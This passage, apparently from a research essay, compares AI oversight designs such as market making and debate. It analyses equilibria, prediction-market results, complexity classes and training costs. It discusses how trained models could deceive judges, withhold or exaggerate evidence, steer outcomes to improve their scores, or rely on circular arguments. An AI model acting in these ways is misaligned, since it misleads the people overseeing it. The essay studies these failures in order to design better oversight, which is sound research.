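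Hubinger's rules may make this forecast even less informative, although neither he nor Shah worked through this step. A predictor that expects the adversary to choose at random expects heads slightly more often than tails, so revealing tails moves its forecast by about 0.52, compared with 0.48 for heads. A myopic adversary would therefore start to reveal tails. Once the predictor had learned to expect tails, revealing heads would earn the adversary more. The two rewards are equal only if the adversary reveals heads half the time, and the predictor's best opening forecast is then 500. If the adversary had plenty of heads and tails to choose from, the forecast would be 500 whatever the true number was.

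If the adversary has enough rounds to reveal every coin, it could do so, and the predictor could give the right answer from the beginning. But then no coin would change the forecast, and the adversary would earn nothing. Shah argued that the adversary could do better by revealing a random coin with some probability and otherwise saying nothing. The predictor would not know what the judge was going to see, so the adversary could expect some reward in every round.

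We can check this argument with a one-round example. Suppose a coin landed heads, and the judge gives heads a probability of 0.5 until the adversary reveals the result.

- If the predictor says 1, revealing the coin earns nothing, while silence leaves the judge at 0.5 and earns 0.5.
- If the predictor says 0.5, silence earns nothing and revealing the coin earns 0.5.
- If the predictor says 0.75, both choices earn 0.25.

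In the only stable outcome, the adversary reveals the coin half the time and the predictor forecasts 0.75. Both models have the correct answer, heads, but neither has an incentive to move the forecast to 1.

More rounds help in this small case. With two rounds, the same calculation gives an opening forecast of 0.875, and each further round halves the remaining error, so with ten rounds the forecast is about 0.9995. The problem therefore becomes small if the adversary has many chances to reveal the decisive fact. It remains in the example with 1,000 coins and ten rounds, where no sequence of messages could lead the judge to the truth.

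### What "myopic" means

Hubinger replied that Shah's adversary was not myopic in the sense he intended, because it withholds coins on the grounds that a policy of withholding them makes the predictor less certain. A myopic adversary, as Hubinger used the term, takes the predictor as it is and chooses whichever message earns the most in the current round. He compared this to causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects. He said Shah's adversary was more like an agent that follows evidential decision theory and also considers what its choice implies about how the predictor was trained.

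Hubinger thought the distinction matters for safety because a model that reasons in the second way could be deceptive even if its objective covered only one step. He acknowledged that market making would fail with such an adversary. Training each step on its own reward avoids encouraging that reasoning, but the model might still learn it. He proposed extra oversight to rule it out, but said it was still largely unknown whether this would work.

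Hubinger's definition does not remove the problem with a single coin. When the predictor outputs 1 in the last round, silence earns 0.5 even if the adversary treats the predictor as fixed and ignores how its own policy affected earlier training. His reply works better against a deliberate plan to keep the predictor uncertain over many rounds.

Shah was more concerned with the training procedure than with the adversary's reasoning. He guessed that training would not lead the predictor to report the truth, even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He also argued that the adversary's training does not define a proper optimisation problem, because each message changes the text that the adversary sees in the next round, but the reward does not account for this effect. The procedure is therefore neither an ordinary two-player game nor a standard problem in which one agent plans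 over time.

### Whether training has somewhere to settle

One way to turn the procedure into a game is to treat each round's adversary and predictor as separate players who care only about that round, as in the calculation for a single coin. Any finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, but the players may have to randomise, and the game may have several equilibria with different forecasts.

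Shah gave a condition under which no equilibrium exists without randomising. The condition is that, whatever answer the predictor settles on, the adversary can say something that would make the judge give a different one. This can happen even when the predictor's answer is true.

For example, suppose the judge will read only one argument. Argument A would leave the judge with a belief of 0.95, and argument B would leave the judge with a belief of 0.50. If the predictor predicts 0.95, the adversary earns more by using B. If it predicts 0.50, the adversary earns more by using A. If it predicts 0.725, halfway between the two, the adversary earns 0.225 with either argument. At equilibrium, the adversary uses each argument half the time and the predictor predicts 0.725, even though the judge never ends up with that belief.

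More rounds could solve this problem by letting the judge read both arguments. But if the judge's belief depends on which argument comes last, the adversary can still keep the predictor uncertain.

Debate has a firmer mathematical basis than market making because it is zero-sum. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected reward, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that much against any opponent. With some simple learning methods, the players' average strategies over time provably approach an equilibrium. Shah thought it should be possible to prove that self-play converges for debate, but saw no comparable reason to expect this of market making.

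Large neural networks do not satisfy the conditions of such proofs, and Irving and colleagues worried that debaters could cycle during training. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the equilibrium is truthful. If the judge finds a lie more convincing than any refutation, both debaters may learn to tell the lie. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg result that does connect equilibrium with correct answers, but only for questions with suitable arguments.

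### When informed traders hold back

A similar problem arises in prediction markets, where traders may profit from delaying or misrepresenting what they know. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) analyses markets that use the logarithmic scoring rule, which pays traders according to the actual outcome. Under this rule, traders who move the forecast to what they actually believe expect to earn the KL divergence between the new forecast and the old one. Market making rewards its free-text adversary with the same quantity.

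The two rewards differ when somebody bluffs. Suppose the forecast is 0.2, and a trader who believes 0.2 is right pushes it to 0.8. The trader expects to lose 0.832 on that move, because the payment depends on the actual outcome. The free-text adversary earns 0.832 for the same move if the predictor follows it.

A trader may still bluff if it can trade again later. It can mislead others into pushing the forecast too far, then profit by correcting it. Chen and colleagues show that whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related.

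In one example from Chen and colleagues, consumers try to predict whether a factory used poor materials. A product made from good materials has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month, and one made from poor materials has a 10% chance. Once the quality of the materials is fixed, each consumer's experience is independent of the others'. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders' information is independent in this way, the only equilibrium is for every trader to report honestly and immediately.

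Suppose both possibilities start at 50% and one consumer's product breaks. That consumer can expect to earn about 0.389 by trading first, but only about 0.378 by trading after another consumer has reported. The difference is small, but it always favours trading first, because the other report may already have revealed some of the same information.

In elections, by contrast, each vote becomes more informative once other votes are known, provided that voters choose independently and the majority decides the outcome. Suppose there are three voters, each equally likely to vote either way, and two of them trade in the market. The first to reveal a vote moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25 and expects to earn about 0.131. The second expects to earn about 0.216, so each would rather wait for the other.

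For independent information of this kind, Chen and colleagues prove that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in finite time. They suggest discounting later trades to make waiting less profitable. The forecast then approaches the one that all the information would support, and the error shrinks exponentially.

Later work calls the information in these two cases substitutes and complements. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, and complements if each is worth more. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) considers a market in which Alice can trade before and after Bob. If their information is substitutes, there is an equilibrium in which Alice reveals everything before Bob trades. If it is complements, there is one in which she waits until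 he has traded. Bob trades only once, so he always does best by revealing what he knows.

In *Informational Substitutes* (2017), Chen and Waggoner extend this to any number of traders and any order of trading. They prove that if the information meets a strict version of the substitutes condition, then in every equilibrium all traders reveal their information at their first opportunity. They also prove that every trader reports honestly at its last opportunity, whether or not the condition holds.

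### What carries over to market making

Per-step myopia makes each round's adversary resemble a trader who will never trade again. That is enough to make a trader honest, because the trader is paid according to the actual outcome. The adversary's reward depends only on the next forecast, so the result about last opportunities does not apply to it. A myopic adversary has no reason to save a fact for later, but it may still benefit from exaggerating that fact.

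The results on substitutes depend on competition between traders with different information. Market making has a single adversary, so if the adversary delays revealing a fact, nobody else will reveal it. Chen and colleagues note that in ordinary financial markets, a trader who alone holds some information will leak it gradually to make more money, much as Christiano feared a liar would. Market making therefore has to rely on myopia, rather than competition, to prevent such delays.

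The marginal value reward is closer to the economists' model, because it pays several advisers with a logarithmic score and compares their messages with the judge's final belief. The advisers all have the same information, and Chen and colleagues point out that traders with identical information should each try to reveal it first. This fits the equilibrium in which the first adviser says everything worth saying. But the advisers' reward depends only on the judge's opinion of what their messages were worth, not on an actual outcome as the traders' reward does.

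Even a myopic adversary could have difficulty with complementary information, such as the steps of a proof, which may mean little to the judge until the last one is in place. If the predictor assigns a low probability to the rest of the proof following, the first step will not move its forecast, and the adversary will not be rewarded for writing it. The predictor could learn to move its forecast after the first step only if the adversary happened to finish the proof in some training runs. An adversary that planned ahead would not have this problem, but it could also plan to drag out its evidence.

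Trainers could copy the economists' remedy and reduce the reward for later rounds. In the example with three facts, each round would have to be rewarded at less than about 31% of the previous round's rate before revealing both "yes" facts together earned more than alternating. That would also leave little reward for late rebuttals, which are how the judge learns of earlier mistakes.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

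A predictor that looked ahead could also gain by steering the adversary towards arguments that make the judge easy to predict. In the example with arguments A and B, the adversary uses A whenever the forecast is below 0.725. A predictor that anticipated this could always report just under 0.725, even though the judge would then always finish at 0.95. Its loss would be about 0.370, compared with 0.588 at the equilibrium where the adversary randomises.

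Once the adversary has settled on A, a myopic predictor would raise its forecast towards 0.95, because it would not consider how the adversary might respond. Hubinger wants this behaviour, even though it brings back the switching between arguments. He objects to steering because a model that learns to shape outcomes to improve its score could also learn to do so after deployment. He notes that the task of prediction does not by itself make a model myopic, since a forecast can affect whether it comes true.

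A joint scoring rule could remove some of this incentive. Trainers would ask two predictors to forecast what the judge will believe after each possible argument, but score only the forecasts for the argument the adversary uses. Each predictor's reward would be its own score minus the other's.

Suppose both predictors honestly forecast 0.95 for A and 0.50 for B. A predictor scored on its own would prefer A, where its expected loss is 0.199 instead of 0.693. Under joint scoring, both predictors earn zero whichever argument the adversary uses, because their losses are equal. If one of them lies about B to steer the adversary towards A, it still earns zero when the adversary uses A, and loses on average when the adversary uses B.

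The rule gives the predictors no reason to steer, but it also doesn't penalize them for lying about an argument that the adversary never uses. It works most naturally with a separate forecast for every possible argument, whereas market making uses a single forecast of the judge's final view after all the arguments. Listing every possible sequence of arguments would be impossible for most questions.

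### When a settled belief is wrong

Even if training works perfectly, the user learns only what the judge would end up believing. Some messages could settle the judge's opinion without giving any good reason, such as one that persuades the judge to stop reading. Trainers can guard against that by requiring the judge to read everything before answering. A message that convinces the judge to distrust all later messages would be harder to guard against, since the judge could read every rebuttal and still ignore it. Such a message may also look much like an honest warning about misleading arguments.

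A persuasive falsehood can also be less obvious than an invented fact. Shah imagined a judge who wants to know the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary says it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the total is probably about 2,500. Both numbers are on the list, but the adversary lied about picking them at random. They are among the largest, and the true total is about 1,000.

Hubinger answered that the adversary would eventually have no reason to use this argument if another argument could undo its effect. Cross-examination might also expose the false claim about random sampling. Shah replied that the correction has to fit into the transcript along with everything else the judge needs. If the judge gives the false estimate even a little weight after reading the correction, the adversary can still earn some reward by repeating the trick.

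A belief can also settle before it is accurate, even if nobody misleads the judge. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the question is whether the results match. Both give a probability of 0.5, so they agree immediately, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) shows that agreement does imply accurate beliefs under a version of the substitutes condition. The two coins fail that condition because they are complements. The result also assumes that people report their honest expectations, and the paper warns that strategic traders may not.

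In market making, both models may see both coins, so the adversary could describe them in one message. But a stable forecast doesn't show whether it did. A judge may stay at 0.5 because the question really is uncertain, or because no message combined the facts that would answer it.

### Questions that take longer than training

Wei Dai, the commenter who asked about liberal democracy in 1690, suggested training until the forecasts converge and discarding any question that takes too long. The remaining questions would all have settled answers, and the hope is that the predictor would learn to forecast settled beliefs in general.

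But training on those questions could not distinguish between two predictors. Suppose every question left in training settles within 50 rounds. One predictor forecasts what the judge would believe at convergence, however long that takes, and another forecasts what the judge would believe after 60 rounds. Both give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss. On a question that takes 10,000 rounds to settle, the second predictor reports the judge's opinion after 60 rounds, which may be arbitrary, and a user sees only a probability from either predictor.

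This problem would be less serious if judges stayed uncertain until they had heard enough, because the second predictor would then report something close to 0.5. Wei Dai doubted that most people could stay uncertain that long. People often form strong opinions on political questions long before they have considered the main arguments.

Hubinger called the second predictor a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the trained model pursues something other than its training objective, although he said the distinction was murky. He guessed that if developers simply scaled up the methods of the time, the model would try to deceive its users. If it was not deceptive, he thought it would probably pursue some odd substitute for the judge's settled belief.

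He was somewhat more hopeful about a model that actually tried to forecast the judge's belief after some number of rounds. He thought a model was unlikely to learn a fixed cutoff, and guessed that it would instead average over many possible lengths, giving longer discussions exponentially less weight. Such a model would still fail on questions that take the judge very many rounds to settle. If the average length was 20 rounds, discussions of more than 1,000 rounds would together get a weight of about 2 in 10²², so a belief that took that long to form would have almost no effect on the forecast.

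Wei Dai worried that people might ask about such questions when they had little time and a great deal at stake, for example when deciding whether to support a system of government run by AI. Hubinger agreed that the risk deserved serious attention. He would prefer to postpone irreversible decisions until people had worked out what they thought, but acknowledged that this might not be possible.

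## How hard a question a limited judge can settle

Some questions depend on more facts than a judge could read. Debate can still settle many of them, because the judge looks only at the part of the argument that the debaters dispute. Rohin Shah doubted that market making could do the same, and he and Hubinger argued about it using the example of adding up a list of numbers.

### Adding a list two numbers at a time

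Suppose the list is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, which adds up to 31. The models can add the whole list, but the judge can add only two numbers at a time.

In a debate, Alice falsely claims that the total is 33. To support this, she says that the first four numbers come to 9 and the last four come to 24. The judge can confirm that 9 + 24 = 33. Bob knows that the last four numbers come to 22, so he disputes that half and ignores the other. Alice then says that 5 and 9 make 14, and that 2 and 6 make 10. Bob disputes the 10. The judge adds 2 and 6, gets 8, and rules against Alice.

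The judge did three additions, while adding the whole list would have taken seven. Each split halves the part in dispute, as in the prime-counting debate, so a list of N numbers takes about log₂ N steps, or about 20 for a million numbers.

Shah argued that market making in its plain form has no such shortcut. If the adversary writes that the last four numbers add up to 24, the judge has no reason to believe it. A later message could correct the claim, but the rules don't require the adversary to keep splitting the disputed half until it reaches a pair that the judge can add. The judge can therefore rely only on sums it has checked itself, so the transcript must include all seven additions, or 999,999 for a list of a million numbers.

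In Shah's view, a debate judge only has to identify the better of two arguments, while a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments it has read. He compared debate to PSPACE and market making to NP, where a complete proof has to fit into the transcript. The comparison is an analogy, not a theorem, and nobody has proved that NP and PSPACE differ, although most complexity theorists believe they do.

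A debate judge may need to read even less if the debaters write more. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and transcript the judge has to inspect. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs, which is at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation with *s* steps. They prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

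Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is too low in general, because 20 is the minimum when every bit matters. If checking a debate about a question of *n* bits takes *n*³ steps, their formula gives about 63 queries. The judge still reads very little, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They leave open whether real language models would show the same pattern, and whether a third debater could reduce the judge's reading further.

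### Quoting the predictor on smaller questions

Hubinger replied that market making could add the list with a single argument if the adversary could quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. He edited *AI safety via market making* to allow this. The judge then accepts only two kinds of argument:

- a list containing one number adds up to that number;
- a longer list adds up to *z*, because the predictor's most likely answer is *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

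Hubinger proves by induction that the adversary can always move the forecast unless the predictor gives the right total immediately. The proof establishes the smallest case, then shows that each larger case follows from the smaller ones.

| List | Predictor's answers that the argument quotes | Only answer the adversary cannot shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 3 |
| 3, 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1 | 4 and 5 | 9 |
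| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 9 and 22 | 31 |

If the predictor gives the wrong answer for a list containing only 3, the adversary can point to the number and earn a reward for moving the forecast. Training therefore pushes the predictor towards answering 3. Once it is right about single numbers, the only argument the judge will accept about the sum of 3 and 1 leads to 4. The same reasoning then applies to lists of four and eight numbers, and for the list of eight the judge has to do only one addition, 9 + 22.

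This method shifts the work from the transcript to training. The total of eight numbers is reliable only if the predictor is right about 15 lists: the eight single numbers, the four pairs, the two halves and the whole list.

The adversary could also shorten its rebuttals by quoting the predictor. Shah had objected that a correction to a misleading argument might not fit in the transcript. Hubinger answered that the adversary could ask the predictor whether the judge should be convinced by the argument, then quote the answer "no". Shah agreed that sufficiently capable models could solve any computable problem if the judge trusts the predictor and this doesn't break training, but he doubted both conditions.

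### From sums to every decidable problem

Hubinger generalised his argument in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), where he claims that market making can reach R, the class of decidable problems. These are the yes-or-no problems for which some program always stops and gives the right answer, however long it takes. The largest class anyone had previously established for such a proposal was NEXP.

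Hubinger's definition of reaching a class is permissive. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult arbitrarily powerful models. A method reaches a class if, for every problem in it, the judge has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly, even if the judge can't verify the answer. The results are lower bounds, so a method might reach a larger class than the one he gives.

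The proof for R replaces the list of numbers with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The judge accepts an argument only if it correctly shows one step of the program, followed by the predictor's answer about how the program will end from there. If the program stops at the next step, the judge sees the result directly. The predictor must therefore be right when one step remains, which makes it right when two remain, and so on back to the beginning.

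The tape may be far too long for the judge to read, so the arguments use pointers to stored pieces of text. The judge opens only the part it needs.

Without pointers, a question can still be about one position on the tape at one moment, such as which symbol is at position *j* after step *i*. The answer depends on a few answers about the previous step. Even if the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a step number has only about 1,000 binary digits, so the judge can read it. This version reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

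The table compares these claims. Each class contains the ones above it.

| Method | Class | What the judge relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Market making as Shah first described it | NP | Only what it can check in the transcript |
| Debate | PSPACE | Each debater exposing the other's errors |
| Market making with quoted answers | EXP | The predictor being right about smaller questions |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Debaters being able to question earlier copies of each other |
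| Market making with quoted answers and pointers | R | The predictor being right about smaller questions, and stored text of any length |

Market making can settle harder questions than standard debate partly because it has pointers and standard debate does not. Hubinger tried to extend debate by induction but failed because the judge can assess only arguments of polynomial length. In 2025, however, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a form of debate with pointers into an arbitrarily large table, which reaches RE, a class that contains all of R. They called the idea silly because no real computer has unlimited memory.

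The extra power in these proofs seems to come from letting the judge rely on the model's answers to smaller questions, not from market making's adversary. Amplification trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that same model, and its basic form has no opponent. Hubinger shows that amplification also reaches R with pointers, and his follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), shows that it reaches EXP without them. (HCH is a name for the idealised result of amplification.)

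### Trusting answers that nobody has checked

Shah's main objection was that the judge would have to trust answers it could not verify. Suppose a partly trained predictor is adding up a list of numbers and gives 12 for the first four, when the right answer is 9. The adversary quotes this 12 and the predictor's 22 for the rest, and the judge correctly confirms that they add up to 34. Training then pushes the predictor towards 34 for the whole list, even if it had already learned the correct total of 31.

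Training can recover from this mistake because the sum of four numbers depends on the sums of pairs, which depend on single numbers that the judge can see. But other arguments may not lead to smaller questions. In Shah's example, the predictor says 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8, and the adversary can defend each answer by quoting the other. Anyone would notice the error with small numbers, but Shah asks us to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can check that one follows from the other but cannot check either by itself.

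Hubinger acknowledged that amplification has the same difficulty. Without a rule that questions must get smaller, several sets of answers may be stable, and the process that selects among them could strongly influence the result.

Limiting the number of steps doesn't stop circular reasoning from producing a wrong answer. Shah imagined a chain of people who pass questions along, each with a smaller budget than the last. The first person has to work out 100 + 100 and asks the second for 2 × 100. The second asks the third for 100 + 100, and the third, who has no budget left, says 150. With a larger budget, the question could go round more times and the answer could still be 150.

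Outside arithmetic, it may not be clear which question is smaller. For example, whether the traveller would enjoy Bali depends on what they would do there, but what they would do depends on what they enjoy. Hubinger thought that, for any computable claim, the judge could in theory require arguments to move towards simpler questions. Shah said this was like claiming that a person could, in theory, write down a reward that captures everything they want.

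I think Shah has the stronger argument in this exchange for any question that nobody yet knows how to solve. In Hubinger's proof, the judge follows a program that solves the problem, so somebody must already know such a program. The PSPACE theorem for debate also allows a different judge for each problem, but that judge only needs a way to score a finished debate.

Another commenter was more hopeful. Suppose the last number in a list is 12 and the predictor gives 143 as the sum of the others. The judge can conclude that the total is 155. A judge who knows that a partly trained predictor is more reliable on short lists should find this more convincing than an argument that starts with a longer list and subtracts. Correct answers would then spread gradually from short lists to long ones. The commenter conceded that this was much less natural when there were no obvious simpler cases, and Shah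 said that was his main point.

### Small errors in a long chain

The induction also needs the predictor to be right at every stage. If it makes a mistake on 1% of questions, independently of its other answers, all 15 answers behind the sum of eight numbers will be right about 86% of the time. For a program with 1,000 steps, which is very short for a computer, all the answers will be right about 4 times in 100,000. If an earlier answer is wrong, training may no longer reward the correct answer to the main question.

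A commenter who raised this problem thought that debate could also reach R if its proof assumed that debaters were right about all smaller questions. The commenter wanted a guarantee that training would give a reasonable signal for some class of problems. Hubinger replied that he had not assumed the smaller answers were correct, since the induction proves them correct one size at a time. He also said that his result guarantees a good signal in the limit of infinite training data. But a real predictor will still make some mistakes when training ends, and the proof does not show how much they matter.

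In the summing task, debate depends on fewer correct answers than market making does. For a million numbers, an honest Alice who makes a mistake in 1% of splits would complete all 20 splits without a mistake about 82% of the time, whereas the predictor would have to be right about nearly two million lists. But Alice still needs to know the totals of some very long lists, and harder problems may require far more calculation. In their 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues criticise the original framework for assuming that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps.

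### Checking samples and charging for steps

Hubinger suggested training the predictor on some of the smaller questions whose answers are used in arguments. If an argument uses the predictor's answer for the first four numbers, the training program would sometimes run the whole procedure on those four numbers too. This could correct the 12 before many other arguments rely on it. Trainers could also choose the questions where a check would be most useful.

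Sampling alone may not break a circular argument, because checking 8 − 5 could lead to checking 2 + 5, which could lead back to 8 − 5. The adversary needs an argument from outside the circle, such as counting up from 5 to 8. It would be rewarded for this because the forecast would move from 2 to 3. Shah himself suggested that circles might not matter, because a true claim usually has many supporting arguments and they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Hubinger thought this was plausible, and both wanted to see experiments.

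In debate, the transcript shows a complete path through the argument, so an opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit in the transcript. Shah considered this an advantage over market making and amplification. If the circular argument was longer, he hoped the debate would end in a draw, or that the debater using it would lose to an opponent who warned early that there wasn't enough time to settle the question.

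Barnes proposed a more definite rule, in which debaters lose part of their score each time they choose a statement to examine further. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each further step subtracts 0.05. A debater who wins with a sound argument that takes three steps finishes with 0.85. A debater with a circular argument could take ten steps, lose 0.50, and never reach anything the judge can check.

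By default, the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters agree on it. If Alice makes a claim she can support only with a circular argument, Bob can give a different answer and pay nothing. Alice loses if she keeps paying until the steps run out. If she doesn't pay, the judge sees two unsupported answers and trusts neither. If Bob gives an honest answer with a finite argument and Alice disputes it, he can pay to follow the argument to its end and win.

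The rule treats a never-ending argument the same way. An answer that relies on one loses to an answer with a finite argument and draws with an answer that has no support. This keeps the judge from accepting endless arguments, but also means a true answer cannot win if its supporting argument is too long to finish. Market making could not adopt the rule unchanged because it has no second debater to offer a competing answer.

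### Why Irving doubts the result for R

Geoffrey Irving thinks complexity classes can help compare these methods. People are unreliable judges, and he expects that, other things being equal, a method that reaches a higher class will better help them notice problems. But he doubts that R is the right class for market making once the analysis includes practical obstacles.

One obstacle is the limited amount of human data. Hubinger's proof needs correct answers about every step of a computation, and a long computation could have more steps than people could ever judge. Irving says the existing formal version of market making leaves out this limit, and that a more realistic version might reach a smaller class of problems but be more useful.

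Irving also points out that a complexity class can be misleading. A well-known theorem shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, which seems to make the second debater unnecessary. But the proof turns the problem into algebra and replaces "true" and "false" with many other numbers. A person who can tell whether a contract clause is misleading still couldn't say what the answer would be if one of the relevant facts had a truth value of 17.

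The theorem for debate avoids this difficulty because it can treat human judgement as a black box that answers ordinary questions. Complexity theorists say that such a result "relativises", and Irving considers this a requirement for any proof about oversight by people. He suspects that further requirements would rule out the result for R, but he calls this an intuition and has no formal model of it.

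### Perfect players and trained models

All these classifications describe optimal models. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, so no trained model will reach the optimum in the proofs. If a method's safety case depends on that optimum, it does not show that the trained model is safe. The first commenter's argument assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE, which is widely believed but unproven. Another commenter objected that computers do solve problems outside P when the inputs are small enough.

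Hubinger agreed with the gist of the argument but did not think it was necessarily bad news for the methods. Researchers would need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. He described his proofs as "something like analogies" that indicate how powerful the methods are in theory. Shah compared them to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. He trusts an algorithm more if it has such a proof, even though the conditions never hold in practice.

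A complexity class also describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, which may have little to do with what people find hard. Shah pointed out that he can decide whether a logical formula with fewer than ten clauses can be made true, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP, but he cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Another commenter argued that an AI that writes a fast program for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency could be extremely helpful to people who had not found one, even if the problem is in P.

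The fact that R is larger than PSPACE is therefore not a good reason to expect a model trained by market making to answer harder questions than one trained by debate. How each proof works may be more informative. Shah found the debate proof more convincing because its players narrow down a disagreement, which is also why he expects debate to encourage honesty in practice. Hubinger's proofs simulate Turing machines, and Shah doesn't expect any of these methods to work that way.

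For market making, the practical question is whether a predictor can learn easy questions first and use them to answer harder ones without accumulating too many errors. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* proposes studying when oversight methods have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how to bound their errors. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate gives a partial answer, but Hubinger's proofs contain no similar condition for market making.

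## What each design costs to train and to judge

Complexity classes don't measure the resources needed to train real models, which are mostly compute for running and updating the models and people's time. Hubinger, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed their designs without reporting a training run, so they offer bounds and arguments about these resources but no measurements. The table gives counts for a single question, derived from each design's rules. In the table, m is the number of statements in a debate, n the number of arguments in market making, N the number of messages from advisers, T the number of steps in a fully written argument, and d the number of times a prover splits a claim.

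| Design | Models trained | Model calls | What the judge reads | Judgements | What training gets | Kept for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player debate | One, playing both sides | 2 answers, m statements | The whole transcript | 1 verdict | One win and the matching loss | The debater |
| Market making | Two | n arguments, up to n + 1 forecasts, plus the adversary's queries | The question and all n arguments | 1 final belief | A loss for every forecast, a reward for every argument | The predictor |
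| Marginal value reward | One, copied as often as needed | N messages, at least one silent turn | All N messages, with a pause after each | N + 1 decisions, then their values | N rewards | The first adviser |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two roles, trained by self-play | An argument of T steps, one objection | The disputed step and the lines it uses | 1, or a poll | One verdict | Both debaters |
| Prover-estimator debate | Two roles, the estimator updated more often | About 2d + 3 turns | One small claim | 1 verdict | d + 2 rewards, one of which needs the judge | The prover |

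### How far one human answer goes

The OpenAI team that experimented with human debaters wanted each judgement to take at most ten minutes. Judging 100,000 debates at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

In two-player debate, those ten minutes produce a single verdict. Training rewards or punishes all of one side's statements together based on that verdict, so it takes many debates to identify which statements mattered.

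Market making gets more training signal from the same ten minutes. With ten arguments, comparing the predictor's forecasts with the judge's final belief gives ten losses, or eleven if trainers run the predictor once more at the end. The losses also show which forecasts were furthest off. The adversary's rewards come almost entirely from changes in the forecast, so computing them takes no further human input.

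But eleven losses provide much less information than eleven judgements, because they all depend on the same answer. If a tired judge says 0.9 when they would normally say 0.6, every loss pushes the predictor in the wrong direction. Averaging out such mistakes still requires more judges or more questions.

The safety checks could cancel out the saving. If applied literally, the oversight terms in *AI safety via market making* would require 20 estimates from the assisted judge for a run with ten arguments, in addition to the final belief. Trainers would probably have to check only a sample of steps or use a model to imitate the assisted judge.

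In market making, the judge also has to reach the right conclusion, not just pick the better argument. Shah expected this to make market making less competitive than debate, because it would either answer fewer questions with transcripts of the same length or need much longer transcripts and so cost more to train.

Letting the adversary quote the predictor shortens the transcript, but Hubinger suggests sometimes running the whole procedure on the quoted answers, which requires more runs and more human answers. Suppose each of ten arguments quotes two answers, and the training program checks 2.5% of the quotations this way. Each run then leads to half a further run on average, so training needs twice as many human answers as it would with no checking. Checking 4% requires five times as many. At 5% or more, the expected number of runs is infinite unless the questions eventually become simple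 enough to settle without quotations.

### Training a model to throw it away

Market making trains two models and discards one. Hubinger thought fine-tuning language models could produce both, but said it was unclear how well this would work. He wanted experiments to test whether the fine-tuned predictor would be better than the original language model at forecasting what people think after seeing the relevant arguments.

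A debate with ten statements takes 12 model calls, including the two opening answers. Market making with ten arguments takes 21 if the adversary asks the predictor no questions, and 71 if it asks five before each argument. An adversary that drafted ten versions of every argument and tested each on the predictor would need 100 drafts and at least 100 extra forecasts.

Longer runs take disproportionately more compute because the models reread the transcript each turn. The predictor and adversary together read the equivalent of 100 arguments in a run of ten equal-length arguments, and 400 in a run of 20. Storing the computation for text they have already read would avoid much of the repeated work.

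Answering a user's question takes only one call to the predictor, or to the debater in two-player debate, so none of the training or judging is repeated. A user who wants reasons as well as a forecast gets less from market making, because the model that learned to write arguments isn't kept after training.

Doubly-efficient debate takes more computation to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine running the debate for every question even after training, without a human judge. The user accepts Alice's answer as long as Bob finds no flaw. Every answer therefore requires a full written argument and an opponent to check it.

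### Letting the number of advisers grow

Under the marginal value reward, the process stops after only two calls at equilibrium. But before training reaches that point, advisers may send many messages, and the judge has to record a decision after each one.

If the decision is a probability with a log score, a formula gives the rewards once the judge has recorded its beliefs. For other decisions, the judge also has to go back at the end and estimate how good each choice was, using everything the advisers said. A judge who considered Alaska, Bali and then Hawaii would have to value all three. With ten messages, one question could require eleven decisions and eleven valuations.

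The equilibrium message may also be long. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh avoid the extreme case, in which the adviser discloses all the information the model has, by making the penalty for doing so infinite. For messages that disclose less, the penalty has to discourage advisers from wasting the judge's time.

A fixed limit on the number of advisers would control the amount of training and judging, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reject it because the advisers might collude. The last adviser in a fixed group would also know that nobody could rebut its answer.

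Trainers could try stopping at random instead. In the fact-checking example, the first adviser earns 0.311 for the misleading claim if nobody replies, loses 0.047 if somebody supplies the context, and earns 0.044 for giving the claim and the context together. Assuming the advisers don't collude, giving both is better whenever the chance of a reply is above about 75%. With an 80% chance of continuing after each message, the process would use at most five advisers per question on average. But the right probability depends on how much an adviser could gain by misleading the judge, which trainers would not know in advance.

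### What the bounds for argument trees count

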